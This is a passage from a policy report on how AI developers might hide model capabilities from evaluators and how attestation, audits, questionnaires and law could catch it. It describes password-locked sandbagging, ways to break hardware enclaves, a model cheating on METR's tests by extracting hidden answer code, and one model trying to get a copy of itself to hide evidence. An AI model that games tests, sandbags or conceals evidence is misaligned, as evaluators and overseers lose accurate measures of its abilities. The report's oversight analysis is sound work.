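Attestation might be most useful for fine-tuning, because an evaluator can't trust the developer's own service to carry it out. An enclave could instead train the model on the evaluator's correct answers, then sign the hashes of the original model and the training data along with the fine-tuned model's score. The evaluator would learn how the deployed weights respond to genuine fine-tuning without receiving a copy of them, although a lock that resists fine-tuning would remain in place. Schnabl and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a step their protocol could accommodate, but they didn't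 build it.

### Trusting the hardware

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made it. Schnabl's prototype depends on Amazon, and Duddu and He assume that the manufacturer is honest. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and develops the Gemini models, so if it certified those chips, it would be vouching for itself when Gemini was tested on them.

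A second problem is that the developer may own the machines or have staff with access to them. Cloud customers mostly worry about a dishonest employee or an intruder, but a developer could have months alone with the hardware and plenty of money. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from indirect signals), attacks that interrupt the processor at chosen moments, and BadRAM, from 2025. BadRAM makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, so that software outside the enclave can interfere with data inside it. The most damaging result would be a stolen signing key, which would let the developer sign a statement about any model without running it.

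Verifiers can reject attestations from firmware with known flaws, because the signed hash covers the firmware. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that faking a result would require breaking all of it. But each machine would then hold the weights and the secret questions, so breaking any one could expose both.

### Feasibility and use in 2026

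A frontier model needs several GPUs to answer one question, and a popular service uses thousands, but until recently Nvidia's confidential mode covered only one GPU at a time. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called scale the central limitation and rated this kind of attestation as needing more research and development before regulators could rely on it. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs and checks the processor and GPUs before releasing any keys.

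That makes it possible to seal one large model, but it doesn't show a regulator what the whole service runs. Each enclave can prove only what it is running itself, so the service could also be using unsealed machines. To rule that out, the regulator would need a full list of the developer's machines or a signed statement with every answer.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how countries could check each other's evaluations. They expected minimal versions of attested testing to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also discussed adding a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with what its owner claims to be running. They thought one version could take less than two years to design and test, and could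 then be fitted to existing chips.

Developers have been slow to offer any of this to customers. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered Nvidia's confidential mode through its API. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document confidential inference, whereas *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* credits Anthropic with publishing a technical approach to it. Both could be right, since Anthropic could have published a design without offering the service.

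In November, Anthropic open-sourced FlashProve, a system for provable inference. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a prototype with an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with a model's output. It also suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The demonstration used Meta's open-weight model, so it doesn't let anyone check which Claude model answered a request.

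Until the hardware is ready, people can do some of the verification. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technical verification, and they expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. An engineer who knows about a trigger could also reveal it, which a matching hash cannot do.

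## Auditing the company, legal duties and penalties

Hiding a capability leaves evidence inside the company, such as special training data and internal test scores that show the model's real ability. An evaluator who only tests the finished model never sees that evidence, but an auditor with access to the company's records and staff might.

### Evidence inside the company

Training records are the most direct evidence of a defeat device. To lock a model with a password, the developer has to collect prompts with deliberately weak answers and fine-tune the model on them. A switch outside the weights leaves traces in the version history of the system prompt or the router. An auditor with a complete list of training jobs could look for data that train the model to fail and have no commercial purpose. A dishonest developer would leave any job that used such data off the list, so the auditor also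 needs an independent record of what the company's computers were doing.

Internal scores help auditors because developers test their models throughout training. If a model completed 70% of a set of hacking tasks in March, and the version the evaluator received in May completed 30%, the developer should be able to explain the drop. Engineers who use the model to find security holes in the company's own software will know how good it is, so an auditor should interview them as well as the people who ran the official tests. Interviews like these don't work for skills that nobody at the company uses the model for, such as designing pathogens.

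An auditor can also predict a model's score from the computing power used to develop it. The usual measure is effective compute, an estimate of the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Suppose a developer's earlier models gained about 10 percentage points on hacking tasks with each doubling of effective compute and rarely strayed more than 8 points from that trend. The latest scored 50%. A new model with four times its effective compute should score about 70%, so a score of 30% would need explaining. To make 30% look normal, the developer would have to claim that the new model used only a quarter of the previous model's effective compute, a sixteenth of the true figure. An auditor who knew how many chips the company had would probably notice, although improvements in algorithms also count towards effective compute and are harder to check.

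Scores on related benchmarks give a second prediction, and customers can check some of those benchmarks themselves. But a low score on one subject can have an innocent cause. For example, the developer might have removed pathogen research from the training data to make the model safer. If the developer's earlier models contained the same lock, the trend across them would also be too low from the start.

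### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company states | Any intentional concealment |
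| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | That the areas it sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
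| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, the auditor tests one system through an API and reads a limited set of internal documents. At the second, it interviews staff across several departments, reruns some of the company's own evaluations, uses the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and compares the audited model's outputs with those of the deployed model. These steps would make a defeat device riskier to use, but Brundage and colleagues say audits at the first two levels are much better at finding mistakes than fraud.

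Third-level auditors can examine any system or decision and would catch most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues write that when the stakes were very high, people would not rely on a third-level audit if they believed the company would exploit any opportunity to deceive its auditors. Only the fourth level is meant to rule out material deception by a well-funded company with a strong motive to cheat. It would involve tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, and rewards for employees who reveal unaccounted-for computing.

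A defeat device is an especially hard case for the third level. One of the paper's example conclusions for that level is that compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power, has found no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. Fine-tuning a lock into a finished model takes so little computing power that it could easily fall below that threshold. At the fourth level, auditors should be able to find even fairly small hidden runs.

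The paper's summary says the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A later passage is slightly less negative, calling the third at least "very difficult" and the fourth "infeasible" today. Compute accounting is hard to do well, and the fourth level also needs hardware attestation that can withstand tampering by the company that owns the machines. No developer has agreed to give outsiders such complete access, either. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon after January 2026.

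For now they recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second for the leading companies. Audits at these levels will still assume that the company isn't trying to deceive the auditor. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would stop a developer from protecting a secret simply by withholding the relevant records.

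### METR's questionnaires

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began asking developers for written assurances when it tested GPT-5 over three weeks in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises some of the answers. OpenAI stated that "relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed in the model", that METR's results fitted the trend in effective compute, and that it knew of no internal tools or techniques that would drastically improve performance. If true, the first and third statements would rule out most defeat devices that hide a capability.

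According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Outsiders could not judge the exact wording because METR had removed it from the public evaluation, as METR staff member Sato explained in an online comment.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, includes a fuller checklist. METR first asks the company to confirm that it did not train or modify the model to "silently" reduce a capability relevant to its safety thresholds. It later asks whether the model has any known capabilities that METR cannot access, such as those available only through an undisclosed API parameter. A company that had installed a password would have to lie in answering at least one of these questions.

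METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers. It asked the company to make them visible to its employees, then sought interviews with staff who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially different. METR received estimates of effective compute but could not verify them directly.

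Anthropic did change one answer after a follow-up question. It had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Detailed questions can therefore correct an honest mistake, but a company that had planned a deception would have prepared its answers more carefully.

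METR went further in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which looked at whole companies instead of single releases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used AI agents internally. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, testing its monitoring systems. Access to internal models helps detect developer sandbagging, because a company would struggle to explain why its engineers use much better models than it submits for testing. But the companies still chose which internal models to show METR.

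METR reused the questionnaire in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning traces, along with updated answers. The tests produced no reliable measurement because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks 11.3 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

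METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This was reasonable, but a dishonest developer could have falsified those scores as easily as it could have tampered with the model.

METR took some reassurance from OpenAI's willingness to report bad behaviour by its models, including one model's attempt to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A company that volunteers embarrassing incidents is probably more honest than one that reports none. However, these incidents mainly reflected badly on the models, and OpenAI could report them without admitting misconduct of its own.

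In its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks for more detailed reports that state the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. It also sends evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its programming tool. This should prevent a lot of accidental underperformance, but a developer that had locked a capability behind a password could leave the password out of its advice.

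### Independence and payment

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to catch confidential information, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" that the public could rely on.

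The arrangement hasn't prevented METR from criticising developers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic had supplied some of the evidence privately. However, a developer might react differently to an accusation of fraud than to a complaint about weak reasoning.

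According to its page About METR, METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies in the form of tokens. Replacing those tokens would be expensive, and a developer that disliked a report could refuse METR access next time.

Commercial auditors face a stronger conflict of interest, because the company they examine usually pays them and can hire someone else. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, while approving accounts that concealed the company's debts. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories in Gujarat, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report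 falsely that a pollution reading met the limit.

Several of these changes could work for AI. Brundage and colleagues want third-level auditors to be paid by someone other than the company, and propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a supervisory body for auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, AI companies would pay into a common assessment fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. No single company could then cut off an auditor's income, though the companies together might still have too much influence.

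### Would the law forbid a hidden switch?

As of December 2026, the main AI laws deal more clearly with false statements about a hidden switch than with the switch itself. A developer might install a switch without lying about it, either by answering no questions or by publishing a low score without explaining how it arose.

| Law | The switch itself | A false statement about it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No ban by name, but a switch that impedes the Commission's own evaluation probably breaks the rules | Banned in answers to the Commission's formal requests for information |
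| EU Code of Practice | Conflicts with a signatory's promise to test properly | Could breach reporting commitments |
| California's SB 53 | No ban, unless it breaches the developer's published safety framework | Banned if it materially misleads about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No ban, unless it breaches the framework | Banned if it materially misleads about compliance |
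| US consumer-protection law | Covered only if it deceives or unfairly harms consumers | Banned if it would matter to consumers |
| US securities law | No direct ban | Banned if it would matter to investors |

The European rules come closest to banning defeat devices. They prohibit technical constraints that impede the Commission's evaluations, which seems to cover software that secretly weakens answers to the Commission's account. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

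Deceiving a private evaluator in Europe is less clearly illegal. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, and a rigged evaluation arguably doesn't meet that requirement. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise, more specifically, to test a model in ways that minimise the risk of underestimating its capabilities. But the Code is voluntary, and neither text lists deliberate sandbagging by a developer as an offence.

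California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company publishing a score it had rigged would probably be making a misleading statement. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it might also cover a false answer to METR's questionnaire.

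The law has gaps, however. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects an honest developer whose model has learned to sandbag. It also covers false statements about catastrophic risk only when the danger is large enough. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a rigged test of political persuasion might fall outside it. And SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not cases in which a developer deceives an evaluator.

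New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to resemble California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk says the act, like California's law, bans misleading statements about compliance, with the same good-faith exception. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says the attorney general can sue over false statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules. The department might use that power to require developers to disclose switches.

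Both state laws could face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

General fraud laws can fill some of the gaps. The Federal Trade Commission sued Volkswagen in 2016 over its "clean diesel" advertisements, and the Securities and Exchange Commission sued it in 2019 for selling bonds while concealing the fraud from investors. But Volkswagen's customers bought a dirtier car than advertised, whereas customers of a sandbagged model get a more capable product than the test suggested. The people at risk are mostly strangers whom someone might harm using the model, and laws written to protect buyers are poorly suited to protecting them. Investors have a better claim because hidden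 legal trouble can lower the value of their shares.

Lying to CAISI, the American testing body, could be a crime. Federal law punishes anyone who knowingly conceals a material fact from the government "by any trick, scheme, or device". That could describe a hidden switch, but courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose the fact, and a voluntary test might not create one. Written questions also help here, because if a developer falsely answers that it did not suppress any capability, a prosecutor can point to that statement and doesn't have to prove a duty to disclose.

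### Whether cheating pays

Cheating pays when the gain B exceeds pL, the chance of exposure times the loss, so the break-even chance of exposure is

p* = B / L

Suppose a false low score lets a developer with $20 billion in annual sales release its model a month early, which is worth $60 million in profit.

| Loss if exposed | L | Chance of exposure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | Not even certain exposure is enough |
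| The EU's maximum fine, 3% of sales | $600 million | 10% |
| That fine and $2 billion in lost business | $2.6 billion | 2.3% |

California's legislature weakened SB 53's deterrent when it amended the bill. The amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The penalty applies to each violation, so several false statements could cost more, but the company in the example would need to commit 60 violations before its total penalties matched its gain.

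Delay also makes a penalty less effective. If investigators took nine years to expose the switch, as with Volkswagen, and the company valued future money 10% less for each year of waiting, a $600 million fine would deter it only as much as an immediate fine of about $232 million. The chance of exposure needed to deter cheating would rise from 10% to about 26%.

Repeated cheating can be more profitable than cheating once. Six releases with the same switch would bring in $360 million. If each carried a separate 10% risk of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If a single $600 million fine covered all six releases, the expected penalty would be about $281 million, which is less than the company would gain. A regulator could prevent this by adding up the penalties for each release or by also confiscating the profits.

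These calculations treat the company as one decision-maker, but an executive might collect a bonus this year and leave before anyone finds the switch. Prison sentences for individuals, like those in the Volkswagen case, and the risk that a colleague will reveal the switch can both deter such a person even when a fine on the company would not.

### Could employees keep the secret?

Many people doubt that an AI company could hide a defeat device because too many employees would know. If n people know, and each has an independent chance r of revealing it in any year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

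1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵗ

If 20 people know for nine years, the chance that at least one speaks out is 84% if each has a 1% chance of doing so per year, but only 16% if each has a 0.1% chance. So people's willingness to speak matters at least as much as how many of them know. Their chances of speaking aren't really independent, because colleagues share the same managers, lawyers and reasons for keeping quiet.

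Car makers have kept comparable secrets for decades. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had used improper fuel-economy tests since 1991. In 2023 an independent committee found that staff at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, had been rigging safety certification tests since 1989. The investigation followed a whistleblower's report, which came more than 30 years after the rigging began. These cases show that a large workforce doesn't guarantee early exposure, but they can't show how long a typical secret lasts, because unexposed frauds aren't in the record.

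AI companies may be less able to keep such a secret. Their employees can easily find other jobs, and many joined because they worry about dangerous AI. But a single engineer could add a line to the system prompt for an evaluator's account, and colleagues who saw it might take it for an ordinary test setting. AI agents now do much of the engineering at these companies, so a manager might need fewer people to build a switch, although the instructions to the agent would leave another record.

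Employees may also have money at stake. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

SB 53 now protects some employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A summary by PolicyRisk adds that large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, and that courts can require an employer to prove it did not retaliate. If an employee knows about a switch but the company has made no false statement about it, a violation of the Act may be harder to show.

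The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, but not contractors, whom the legislature removed from the bill. An infrastructure engineer who noticed an odd routing rule might therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. American securities law awards whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar bounties for people who reveal hidden computing.

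An auditor can use these protections by asking about complaints. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over its risk report, and the company replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. This is weak evidence, since a frightened employee might have told nobody. Private interviews with people the auditor picks at random would be better than interviews with volunteers.

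### The case for an explicit ban

Ferrara argues that AI law should borrow from emissions law by requiring comparisons of test and ordinary behaviour and allowing third parties to take legal action. A simple version of the ban could forbid developers from making a system perform differently because it is being evaluated, unless they have told the evaluator.

If the law required developers to list every feature that treats evaluators differently, as car makers list their auxiliary devices, leaving one out would be an offence that investigators could prove from the company's records. The rule would cover a developer that says nothing about such a feature. Employees would also have a clear offence to report and wouldn't have to judge whether the feature creates a catastrophic risk.

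One objection to a ban is that it would also prohibit legitimate differences between the tested system and the one customers use. Developers remove safeguards for official tests, filter dangerous requests and try new versions on some of their customers. Most of these practices would be lawful once the developer had told the evaluator about them. Disclosing them in a confidential list would also avoid showing attackers how the safeguards work.

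A strict ban would also discourage developers from checking whether their models had learned on their own to fail tests. The law could instead require developers to report such behaviour when they find it, and penalise only those that install a switch or knowingly rely on one.

Critics could also reply that fraud law already covers the worst cases and that a ban would not help investigators find a switch. The second point is stronger. Europe, like the United States, had banned defeat devices in cars, but Volkswagen confessed to American regulators, who could refuse to approve its next models.
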